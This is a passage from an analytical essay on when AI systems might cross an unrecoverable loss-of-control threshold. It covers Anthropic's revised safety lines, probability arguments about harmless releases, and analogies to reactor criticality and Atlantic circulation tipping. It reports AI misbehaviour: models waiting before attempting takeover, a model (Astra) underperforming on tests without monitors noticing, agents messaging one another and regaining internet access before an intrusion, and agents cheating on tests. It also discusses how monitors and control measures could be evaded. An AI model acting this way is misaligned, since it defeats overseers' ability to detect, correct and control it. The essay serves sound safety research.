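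The replacement milestone requires more capability than the original, since a model can copy files between computers long before it can do a researcher's job. Even so, later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's reason for the change. By February 2026 a Claude model could copy an AI system to a prepared machine in 81 per cent of runs, and this ability alone had not caused a catastrophe. Anthropic had also adopted the ASL-3 safeguards by then because of biological weapons, so the demotion made less practical difference than critics feared. On balance the change looks like learning, though Anthropic explained it poorly.

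The removal of the entry-level researcher line in February 2026 was less well justified. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this line, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the line and kept only the more demanding one. It no longer promised the detailed case about misalignment that crossing the lower line would have required. The reasons that Williams and Freund report concern the burden of the old commitments, and do not explain why an entry-level researcher was the wrong place for a line. Mowshowitz lists among the old policy's failings that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient", and this case fits that description.

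The rewrite can reasonably be defended, because the new policy applies to the danger of sabotage earlier than the old one did. Before the rewrite, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every clearly more capable model, whether or not that model had crossed the line. The February version added the line for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which requires only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and concealment. However, Anthropic now promises to describe the risk, whereas it previously promised to make the case that it had dealt with the risk.

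It is also uncertain how much later AI reaches the remaining research line. AI might double the pace of progress before it could fully replace even a junior researcher. Anthropic determined in November 2026 that the remaining line had been crossed, so the change delayed the trigger by nine months at most. That is still a long delay, because at the current pace the time horizons METR measures grow more than fivefold in nine months. The November decision counts in Anthropic's favour, because it declared the line crossed even though it had narrowed the definition in July.

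Timing alone can't prove bad faith. A company learns most about a line when its models get close to it, so honest corrections will often come late too. The incentive not to declare a crossing would also have been hard to notice while every model was far below the line. But a late move to a higher line should require stronger evidence, and outsiders should expect the company to explain what was wrong with the old milestone as well as what burdens keeping it imposed. A company could make such a move more credible by announcing, when it first draws a line, which findings would persuade it to change the line.

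## What harmless systems reveal about where the threshold lies

People have kept or regained control of every AI system so far, but that doesn't guarantee they will keep control of the next, slightly stronger one. A long run of harmless releases can still look like a good reason to move a safety line to a higher capability level. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases a policy on a version of this reasoning. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. At the time, it expected AI to become world-changing in one sudden jump, and thought it could prepare only by treating weak systems with outsized caution. It now expects systems to become more useful in a continuous series, and plans to make each one safe by learning from the one before. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the statement favours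 releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

The physicist Richard Feynman criticised similar reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), written after the space shuttle Challenger broke up that year. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, and NASA officials took the success of those flights as evidence of safety. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". But the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning that something was wrong. Feynman compared relying on the earlier successes to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

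### When the next step becomes riskier

In Russian roulette, how much comfort a harmless shot gives depends on the rules. If the players put one bullet in a six-chamber revolver and spin the cylinder only once, the risk rises from one in six on the first shot to one in five on the second, because only five chambers remain. If they spin it before every shot, the risk stays at one in six. If they spin it every time but aren't sure the revolver is loaded, each harmless shot makes it more likely that the revolver is empty, so the risk falls.

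The same reasoning applies to AI. Let F(c) be the probability that the unrecoverable threshold lies at or below capability level c. If models have reached c without crossing it, and the next step adds d, the chance that this step crosses the threshold is

(F(c + d) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c))

The numerator is the probability that the threshold lies within the next step. The denominator is the probability that it lies anywhere above c, the only possibility left once people know that every level up to c was below the threshold.

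| Belief about the threshold | Risk of the first step | Risk of the sixth step, after five safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| It is surely within the next ten steps, and equally likely to be in each. | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| There is an even chance that it is not within ten steps. Otherwise it is equally likely to be in each. | 5 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| Every step carries a 10 per cent risk, however many have been safe. | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
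| There is an even chance that every step carries a 20 per cent risk, and an even chance that no step carries any. | 10 per cent | 4.9 per cent |

Someone who is sure that the threshold is within ten steps should grow more worried with each safe one, and by the tenth step a crossing is certain. Suppose someone else starts with an even chance that the threshold is further away. After five safe steps, the chance that it is within the range has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent, but that 33 per cent is spread over only five remaining steps, so the next step is riskier than the first was. The same five safe releases can therefore support both optimism about the whole range and pessimism about the next step.

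The risk falls only if the probability that the threshold lies in the next step shrinks proportionally faster than the probability that it lies anywhere above the present level. This can happen if people thought the threshold was probably low and models have since passed the levels they feared most. It can also happen if people think that all steps are alike and that perhaps none is dangerous, as in the last row of the table.

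The belief that every step in AI capability carries the same risk is hard to defend. A chatbot that could not write a working program would have been harmless whether or not a much stronger model could take over, so its harmlessness is no evidence about the stronger model. Even if every step did carry the same risk, a perfect record would rule out only a large risk. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, there would still be a 55 per cent chance of getting through 30 releases safely.

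The answer also depends on what counts as an equal step. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between a time horizon of one hour and one of 1,024 hours, a range of ten doublings. If it is equally likely to fall in each doubling, the risk is 10 per cent for the first doubling and 20 per cent for the sixth, given that the first five were harmless. If it is equally likely to fall in each hour, the risk is 0.1 per cent for the first doubling and 3.2 per cent for the sixth, from 32 hours to 64. Nobody knows which scale is right, or whether time horizon is a suitable measure.

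### Silent crossings

People might not know if they had already crossed the threshold, although the formula assumes they would. The threshold concerns what AI systems could do, and a system that could take over might not try. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* points out that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, whichever of the four kinds of decisive strategic advantage is involved.

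A system might not attempt a takeover because it doesn't want power, because it hasn't worked out that it could succeed, or because it is waiting. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt has a probability of success, so each new system may be more likely to succeed than the last, with no single moment at which AI systems become able to take over. A system with a 40 per cent chance today might do better to wait until people have given it more access.

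Harmless behaviour is good evidence that a model is below the threshold only if a model above it would probably have acted visibly by now. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is above the threshold, and that such a model would act visibly with probability 0.1 while they watch it. Seeing nothing multiplies the odds of one to four by 0.9, which lowers the chance only to 18 per cent. If the probability of acting visibly were 0.9, seeing nothing would lower the chance to 2.4 per cent.

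Watching for longer helps if the model is equally likely to act in each period, whatever it did before. Ten quiet periods would then reduce the 20 per cent to 8. But a model with a reason to wait in January may still have it in October. In the extreme case, one dangerous model in ten acts in the first period and the other nine never act, so quiet periods after the first add no evidence and the figure stays at 18 per cent.

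In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) doubts that AI systems could hide what they can do while waiting to act. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, which selects against models that hold back. People would therefore have seen a model do something slightly less impressive before one could do something catastrophic. This is a good reason to expect that developers will know roughly what their models can do, although OpenAI's Astra could already underperform on tests without the company's monitors noticing. It is a weaker reason to expect that they will notice a model crossing the threshold, because a model can do its best at every task and still wait to seize power. Christiano also accepts that catastrophically risky systems could exist before there is any consensus that they are dangerous.

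### Harm that arrives late

Crossing the threshold could also start a disaster that takes time to become visible. For example, an AI system might corrupt the training of its successors, which could then behave well for years before doing any harm. The events of July 2026 involved a short delay of this kind, because OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face more than two months after the agents began leaving one another messages.

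In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) analyse delays like these in an economic model, with pandemics and climate change as examples. A planner controls some quantity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Passing an unknown level triggers a catastrophe, which strikes after a random delay, and the planner sees nothing until then. Similarly, a skater on thin ice may not notice that it has cracked until it breaks some time later.

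Economists had mostly modelled such dangers in one of two ways. Some assumed that the catastrophe was already on its way, and others that it struck as soon as anyone crossed the threshold, so that a lack of disaster proved that nobody had. People who infer safety from harmless releases are making the second assumption. Liski and Salanié instead calculate the "legacy of the past", which is the probability that an earlier step has already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet struck. For a single step that had probability q of triggering it, the legacy after t years is

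q e^(−λt) / (1 − q + q e^(−λt))

where 1/λ is the average delay in years. If q is 20 per cent and the average delay is two years, the legacy falls to 13 per cent after one quiet year and 3 per cent after four.

The pace matters when there are several steps. Suppose again that the threshold is certain to lie within ten equal steps, and that developers have just taken the fifth without visible harm.

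| | Harm is immediate | Average delay of two years, one step a year | Average delay of two years, one step every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of having crossed already** | 0 | 32 per cent | 44 per cent |
| **Chance of having crossed if they take the sixth step at once** | 20 per cent | 45 per cent | 55 per cent |

Every column has the same five models with the same clean record. Faster progress makes that record less reassuring because recent advances have had less time to cause visible harm.

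Whether a high legacy calls for caution depends on how much retreating would limit the damage. If it would help little, the planner in the model does best to press on and enjoy the benefits while they last, a policy that Liski and Salanié call fatalism. If it would help a great deal, the planner may do best to pull back at first and return to the earlier level as time passes without a catastrophe. In their pandemic example, the planner imposes a strict lockdown and gradually relaxes it. The case for pulling back applies to AI if people could still remove models from power grids and data centres before the harm arrived.

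Two assumptions limit how well Liski and Salanié's model applies to AI. They assume that the risk of triggering a catastrophe never falls as the planner reaches higher levels, which excludes the most reassuring case. They also assume that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to strike at any moment. An AI system waiting for a better opportunity would be quiet at first and more likely to act later, so quiet early years would be less reassuring than the formula suggests.

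### How far lessons carry over

Developers can study a harmless system as well as note that it was harmless, but how much this would teach them about a system above the threshold is in dispute.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky argues that a safe test situation differs from the dangerous one, "not least because it is safe". One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer probe, launched in 1992. NASA understood the physics, had flown earlier probes, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. It still lost contact with the probe 330 days into the flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up for 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky accepts that the probe would have failed sooner without the earlier lessons, but argues that NASA had not learned enough.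 He expects the difference between an AI that could not take over and one that could to be far greater than the difference between a test chamber and space.

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal beforehand. Researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and study how an AI might deliberately look better behaved than it is. He also thinks developers don't need to go from weak systems to strong ones in one leap, because they can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. But he concedes that nothing forces developers to use these opportunities, since they can build valuable products without solving alignment.

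Carlsmith distinguishes having only one try from being unable to learn enough before it. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt by working up to it in less dangerous conditions, and AI developers might catch a failed takeover attempt and learn from it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith proposes rehearsing the leap from safe situations to dangerous ones. In his example, developers train an AI not to press a tempting button when it talks to fans of several American football teams, then test whether it also leaves the button alone with fans of a few teams left out of the training. If it does, they have good reason to expect the same with yet another team. They have less reason to expect safe behavior when the AI first gets a real chance to take over, because that situation may differ from every safe case in a way that matters.

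Carlsmith writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, which are far fewer than those we can imagine.

Near misses are some of the best evidence available, if people treat them as warnings. Feynman thought that unless the space shuttle's real risk was tiny, a reasonable number of flights would show troubles and near failures that engineers could use to estimate that risk. In July 2026, OpenAI said that incidents had led it to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks. It turned the failures into tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. The lessons clearly carried over in this case, but only between situations that people could survive.

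How much a near miss, or a year without one, reveals about the threshold depends on how well dangerous models hide. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that current models are one step below the threshold. Suppose also that people would have a 60 per cent chance of catching such models attempting something serious in a given year, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching much weaker models. Catching an attempt then raises the probability that current models are one step below the threshold from 20 per cent to 60, and a year without a catch lowers it to 10. But stronger models may hide their attempts better, so that people would have a 10 per cent chance of catching them and a 60 per cent chance of catching the weaker ones. In that case, a year without a catch raises the probability from 20 per cent to 36.

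Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems will try to mislead their testers. Carlsmith considers this the hardest part of the problem. If developers could rule it out, he thinks the rest would be much more like ordinary science, since there would be no special reason for good behaviour to stop when the danger became real. But it is hard to rule out, because AI systems that deceive their testers are also the ones most likely to pass for honest.

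A commenter on *Irretrievability* argues that work with weaker systems can substantially change the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at each capability level. If so, F depends on what people do between steps. Suppose the threshold was certain to be within ten steps and equally likely to be at any of them. After five safe steps, the risk at the next would normally have risen from 10 to 20 per cent. But if people used that time to strengthen their defences, so that the threshold was now equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps, the risk would be back to 10 per cent. Developers can't assume this lower risk just because they have released five harmless models.

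Carlsmith advises developers to test a more capable model where it can do little harm before giving it its first dangerous opportunities, because it is easier to predict how a familiar model will respond to a new opportunity than how a newly changed model will respond to it. But safe test settings become scarcer as capability grows. It may be unsafe even to hold a long conversation with a sufficiently persuasive AI, or to run one with sufficient hacking skill on an ordinary network, so developers may have few safe ways to study the models closest to the threshold.

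## Setting a margin: what nuclear engineering and tipping-point science offer

A margin is the distance people deliberately keep between the present level and the level they believe is dangerous. Nuclear engineers have kept such margins for more than 80 years, below a threshold they know exactly. Climate scientists face a harder problem, because they suspect that the Atlantic Ocean's circulation could collapse but do not know at what point. Writers on AI borrow from both fields.

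### A threshold with a known value

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, usually two or three, some of which may split other atoms. The textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction is subcritical and fades if k is below 1, critical and sustains itself if k is exactly 1, and supercritical and grows if k is above 1. After 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons become about 370 if k is 0.99 and about 2,700 if k is 1.01.

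Neutron generations can follow one another in a tiny fraction of a second, so even k = 1.01 would be unmanageable. Reactors are controllable because a small share of neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, emerge late, between milliseconds and minutes after the atom splits. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, its power rises slowly enough for people to respond. At a k of about 1.0065, known as prompt criticality, the reaction can sustain itself without them. Above that point, power can rise too fast for anyone to intervene.

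Engineers can find the critical point without reaching it. They put a steady source of neutrons inside the fuel and count how many neutrons come out. Each source neutron starts a chain that fades, and the whole chain contains on average

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. The count therefore rises towards infinity as k approaches 1. Infinity is hard to plot, so engineers divide the original count by the current one. The result equals 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical point. Suppose the source alone gives 100 counts a second, and engineers add fuel in steps of 10 kg.

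| Fuel | Counts per second | 100 divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 kg | 125 | 0.80 |
| 20 kg | 167 | 0.60 |
| 30 kg | 250 | 0.40 |
| 40 kg | 500 | 0.20 |

Each step lowers the last column by 0.2, so a straight line through the points reaches zero at 50 kg. The engineers have located the threshold without assembling more than 40 kg. The signal also strengthens closer to the threshold. The count would double to 1,000 at 45 kg and reach 5,000 at 49 kg.

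In practice, early measurements can overestimate how far away the critical point is. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, gives an example in which operators gradually withdraw the control rods that absorb neutrons. The solution in DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* puts the critical point at about 13 inches of withdrawal. A line through the starting count and the reading at two inches would have put it at 22 inches, and the estimate settles near 13 only from the four-inch reading onwards. According to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the points usually form a curve rather than a straight line, and some curves overestimate how much fuel it takes to reach the critical point. A careful team therefore adds only a small fraction of the fuel that the line suggests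 is still needed, then measures again.

A careful team also waits between steps, because the neutron count takes longer to settle the closer k is to 1. In 1951, experimenters at the Hanford Works in Washington state withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a plutonium solution in steps, with too little time between them, and the reaction ran away. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes this accident and another at Los Alamos a few months later, neither of which injured anyone. The Los Alamos team had assembled nine uranium plates and then ten. Two people independently miscalculated whether 11 would be safe, and nobody drew the required graph, which would have shown clearly that 11 was unsafe.

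### The first reactor

Enrico Fermi's team used this method in 1942 to build the first reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reports that the team first built 30 smaller, subcritical piles. As the full-sized pile grew, they measured its activity and extrapolated to predict the layer at which k would reach 1.

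They needed these measurements because their advance estimates were wrong. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Those estimates erred toward a larger pile to make sure it would work, which made them less safe. A team that had relied on them and built straight to the planned height would have gone well past the critical point.

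On 2 December, an assistant drew the last control rod out by a foot or less at a time. After each step, Fermi correctly predicted where the neutron level would settle. At 3.25 pm he correctly predicted that it would keep climbing. The team let the reaction run for 28 minutes before stopping it. Even with every absorber out, k would have been only about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. With a rod one centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

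### The margin in fuel handling, and how it fails

People who store nuclear fuel never want k to reach 1. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Criticality accident requirements* generally limit k in storage racks to 0.95. Plant operators must calculate k as if the racks held the most reactive fuel allowed and had flooded with pure water, which slows neutrons and makes them better at splitting atoms. The result must hold with 95 per cent probability at a 95 per cent confidence level. In the 50 kg example, a k of 0.95 would allow 47.5 kg. The pessimistic assumptions add to this 2.5 kg margin. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* also require that no accident be possible until at least two unlikely and independent changes have occurred.

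All this protects people only if they stay within the conditions the engineers assumed. In September 1999, three workers at the JCO fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution in batches containing at most 2.4 kg of uranium. The plant's licence required them to store the solution in columns shaped so that many neutrons would escape. But the drain under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product containers, so the workers poured the solution into a wide tank instead. Each batch was within the limit, but they poured one after another into the same tank, and a chain reaction began while they were pouring the seventh.

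The same 45 litres would have been far below critical in the columns. In the tank, the reaction continued for nearly 20 hours, and two of the workers later died. The licence had stated that such an accident was not credible, so the plant had no alarm system designed for one.

A margin can also disappear without anyone breaking a rule that day. At Windscale in England in 1970, workers transferred a batch of solution containing 300 g of plutonium, about half the smallest amount that can go critical. They didn't know that solvent trapped in the vessel had been drawing plutonium out of earlier batches, perhaps for two years, and now held about 2.15 kg. The trap that held the solvent was a safety feature meant to control contamination. McLaughlin and colleagues use this case to show that calculating the probability of an accident in a specific process is impractical. Engineers knew the critical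 value of k exactly but could not say how likely people were to cross it by mistake.

### Warning signs when nobody knows the threshold

Lakes, ice sheets and ocean currents can also change abruptly, but nobody has a formula like the one for k to show how close they are to doing so. In a 2009 paper in the journal *Nature*, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described warning signs that many such systems might share.

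A ball in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further between nudges. Scientists call the longer return critical slowing down. In the simplest model, the system's distance x from its resting point follows

dx/dt = −λx + random disturbances

where λ is the rate of recovery. Two measurable quantities depend on λ. The variance, or how widely x fluctuates, is proportional to 1/λ. The autocorrelation, or how closely each value resembles the one before, is e^(−λ) for values one time unit apart. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Scientists look for rises in both, without needing to know where the threshold is.

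The warning tends to come late. In the standard model of a tipping point, λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance, so the variance doubles only when conditions have moved three quarters of the way to the threshold. In the reactor example, the neutron count doubles at the halfway point. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting parts, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point.

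### The Atlantic circulation

The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes climate tipping elements as large parts of the Earth system that may shift into a qualitatively different state. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated how much global warming might tip each of them. For the Greenland ice sheet, their range was 0.8 to 3°C, with a best estimate of 1.5°C. For the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north at the surface and cold water south at depth, it was 1.4 to 8°C, with a best estimate of 4°C. The world has already warmed by more than 0.8°C, so it is too late to stay below the whole Greenland range.

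The Atlantic circulation is the best-known test of whether warning signals can narrow such a range. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model. The signals gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The main instrument array measuring the circulation directly has operated since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic* cites an estimate that the array would need 29 to 67 years of data just to detect a decline.

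*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea-surface temperatures, which go back to the 19th century, as a stand-in for the circulation's strength because the direct record is short. From the rising variance and autocorrelation of these temperatures, it estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that the uncertainties were too large to support any such date. The method assumes a particular kind of tipping point, temperature is an imperfect stand-in, and the older records have gaps. When Ben-Yami's team allowed for uncertainty in the data, the same method gave dates from 2050 to after 8000.

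Other researchers have looked for signals based on how the circulation works. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse and found that a minimum in the fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic gave early warning. Observations suggested that the real circulation was heading towards tipping. The usual statistical signals were less reliable in the same simulation, because the result depended on which years the team analysed. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, ran an ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993, but no such jump.

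Scientists understand the physics of the circulation and can measure it, but they still disagree about whether its threshold is decades away or much further. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that several indicators are consistent with an approaching tipping point, while other recent work has found mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. None of the main climate models in the latest UN assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the assessment was less confident than earlier ones that no such collapse would occur. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises doubts about whether the simulated collapses are true transitions between two stable states, since some may be temporary responses.

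### False alarms, silent tipping and safe overshoot

Warning signals can also fail in systems that people can watch closely. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested them on honey bee colonies and found no warning that a beekeeper could have acted on. It cites studies that found such signals had falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice and also precede changes that are not catastrophic. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that, with hindsight, researchers can choose data, filters and alarm levels that identify past tipping points accurately but produce false alarms or missed warnings when applied to the future. The paper also describes linked systems in which the first to tip gives a warning, but the one it causes to tip does not.

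Some tipping gives little warning in principle. A large random shock can push a system into another state even while its usual resting point is still stable. A system can also tip because conditions change too quickly, just as someone carrying a full cup can cross a room without spilling at a walk but not at a run. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) develops warning signals for this second kind of tipping, which has no fixed danger level.

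A sharp threshold may not exist. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that a large analysis of field data rarely detected threshold-type responses in ecosystems. It suggests that variety and adaptation within an ecosystem can make its response gradual. Human society is also varied, so it may not have a single tipping point.

In 2021 Paul Ritchie and colleagues also showed that a climate system can pass its tipping threshold and still recover, if conditions return to the safe side quickly enough compared with the speed at which the system tips. An ice sheet that takes centuries to melt leaves much more time to turn back than a forest that can die within decades. The time available also depends on the overshoot, which is how far conditions go past the threshold. In the standard model, this time is inversely proportional to the square root of the overshoot,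 so an overshoot a quarter as large leaves twice as long.

### Looking for a k in AI

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses k to explain how steady progress in AI could have sudden effects. A fading reaction becomes a runaway one when k rises from just below 1 to just above it, even though the neutrons hit atoms no harder than before. The analogy is a fair reply to the claim that smooth progress rules out abrupt change, but it is not evidence that AI has such a threshold or that one is near. It also does not help set a margin. To do that, engineers rely on several things that AI developers may lack.

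| | Reactor | Atlantic circulation | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity that determines the danger** | k | Strength of the circulation and the fresh water entering it | None agreed |
| **Signal near the threshold** | Neutron count rises without limit | Slower recovery, with disputed results | Visible misbehaviour might rise or fall |
| **Scale for the remaining distance** | 1 − k | Degrees of warming or volume of fresh water | None |
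| **Repeated approaches** | Routine | In simulations | Only below the threshold |

k is so useful because it takes account of the surroundings as well as the fuel. In 1957, staff at Los Alamos moved a large block of graphite and plastic close to Lady Godiva, a bare uranium sphere that they used to make short bursts of neutrons. The block probably reflected more neutrons back into the sphere than they expected, and the burst was 12 times the usual size. The uranium had not changed, just as the model that ran ten data centres was the same as the one that ran 950. An engineer can recalculate k for a new arrangement. Nobody can combine a model's abilities, its number of copies, its permissions and the world's defences into one number with a known critical value.

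Some routes to loss of control have a rough equivalent of a reactor's multiplication factor. Progress accelerates when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1 and slows when they are below it. For AI systems that copy themselves, the equivalent is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before people remove it. But people may still be able to stop a growing population of copies. The unrecoverable threshold is therefore more like prompt criticality, the point past which a chain reaction grows too fast for anyone to respond. AI development also has delays, such as months-long training runs and the need for human approval, but companies may remove some of them as they automate more of the work.

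*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the research group EleutherAI, attempts a more general version. It models a race between AI systems that cooperate with people and AI systems that do not. People and cooperative systems do useful work, improve monitoring, and accidentally produce some uncooperative behaviour, called leakage. Uncooperative systems spread their behaviour to others and get better at evading monitoring. In the central estimate, about a quarter of all AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes in the assumptions tip the outcome to a full takeover.

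Those numbers deserve little weight, because EleutherAI is very uncertain about how fast uncooperative behaviour spreads and how much of it leaks out. The model's structure is more useful, since it suggests what to measure. At present, almost all the uncooperative behaviour in the model is leakage, which is like the source neutrons in a subcritical pile, while spreading is like the chain reaction. If each uncooperative system made 0.5 others uncooperative on average, the total would be twice the leakage. At 0.9, the total would be ten times the leakage, and at 1 or more it would grow without any further leakage. A developer who could measure this average would have something close to k, at least for this route.

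### Signals that an AI system could hide

AI systems, unlike neutrons, can change their behaviour when someone is counting, so a count of misbehaviour might fall as they approached the threshold. EleutherAI accepts that seeing less misbehaviour as AI improves would be good news but far from a guarantee. It argues that deception would distort observations sooner than it would change how fast uncooperative behaviour leaks and spreads. It therefore proposes keeping old models and testing them again with newer tools. If testers find 10 kinds of misbehaviour in a model this year, 20 in the same model next year and 21 the year after, the first test missed about half, and the later ones are probably close to complete. Retesting would improve on a single test, but it estimates only what testers missed in old models, and a new model might hide misbehaviour in ways the old ones could not.

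Critical slowing down suggests another signal, the time people need to recover from an incident. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in July 2026, 11 days after the company's agents had regained internet access. If similar incidents took longer and longer to detect and contain, that would suggest people were losing their ability to recover. It would be difficult to get enough similar incidents to compare. The statistical methods also assume that conditions change slowly while the system recovers from many small disturbances, but the time horizons of AI models now double in less than four months. Companies could repeat the same drill, but it would measure only their response to a kind of incident they had anticipated.

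Reversing a brief overshoot is also less certain with AI than with an ice sheet. Developers who unknowingly crossed the unrecoverable threshold might still withdraw the model before it acted, but the time they had would depend on the model's decisions and speed. OpenAI's agents needed only four hours to find a way to cheat on any problem in their test.

### No scale for the remaining distance

Even a developer who knew which future model would cross the threshold would struggle to say how far below it current models were. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra unit always represents the same increase. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, since the step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C.

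Time horizons are expressed in minutes and hours, but Lewis argues that these units do not measure capability directly. If they did, the 426-minute increase from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd. Lewis suggests that people take exponentially longer over tasks as the tasks get harder, so a steady gain in ability could produce exponential growth in time horizons. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points on the underlying test.

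The size of a margin depends heavily on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose the unrecoverable threshold were at a horizon of 1,000 hours and the best model had reached 27. Models would have come less than 3 per cent of the way measured in hours, but about two thirds of the way measured in doublings from a one-minute horizon. A rule to stop at 95 per cent of the dangerous level would mean stopping at 950 hours on the first scale and about 580 on the second.

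Combining many benchmarks does not solve the problem. Epoch AI's capabilities index assumes that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, and the assumed shape determines how large each step in capability appears. Test designers also keep writing new tests suited to the latest models. Lewis thinks this could explain why both the index and METR's time horizons seemed to speed up in 2024, since companies had begun to release reasoning models and testers were giving them more tests of reasoning. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and the acceleration may be real, but agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it appears.

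Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so their readings disagreed. Scientists eventually built a sound temperature scale by improving their instruments and their theory together. Lewis doubts that AI will be as easy to measure, partly because it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water. The threshold for loss of control would be one such point, but it is unknown.

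Safety lines still have meaning if Lewis's argument is right, because deciding whether a model is above a line only requires ranking models, which Lewis accepts that benchmarks can roughly do. Saying how much room is left, or extrapolating to a threshold as Fermi's team did, requires a scale. A company could instead state its margin in time, such as six months of progress at the current rate. But if AI research sped up fivefold, that margin would last only a little over five weeks.

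### Approaches that nobody can repeat

Engineers trust the reciprocal graph because people have drawn it many times and then gone on to reach the critical point. People have also crossed that point by accident, and McLaughlin and colleagues describe 22 such accidents in processing plants and 38 with reactors and experiments. Some of the accidents killed people, but engineers could still find out what had gone wrong and change the procedures. Climate scientists have only one Atlantic circulation to observe, but they can simulate its collapse repeatedly and look for traces of abrupt changes in the distant past. Researchers have no past case of an irreversible loss of control of AI to study, and a simulation of one would depend on the assumptions they wanted to test.

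Even a careful approach can end badly if the system is not in the state that people think it is. At Livermore in California in 1963, a team raised a uranium core into a set of surrounding rings in steps, measuring the neutrons after each one. Seven steps went as expected. Just after the eighth, the assembly became highly supercritical, and about 15 kg of uranium burned. The core had probably been slightly off centre and lifted some of the rings with it, so that k jumped when the rings dropped into place. The earlier measurements were correct, but the parts were not arranged as the team believed when it took them. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, as Astra could.

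The Livermore team had planned for the possibility that their measurements would mislead them. They worked behind heavy shielding, and nobody received a serious dose of radiation. AI developers can copy that part of nuclear practice without knowing where the threshold is. Just as fuel stores must stay subcritical even when flooded, a company could assess a model as if it already had the widest access customers were ever likely to give it. It could also protect critical systems so that the model could reach them only if two independent safeguards failed. It is unclear how much protection this would give because, unlike water flooding a fuel rack, a capable model might look for a single method that defeats both safeguards.

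## What a perfect capability forecast would and would not settle

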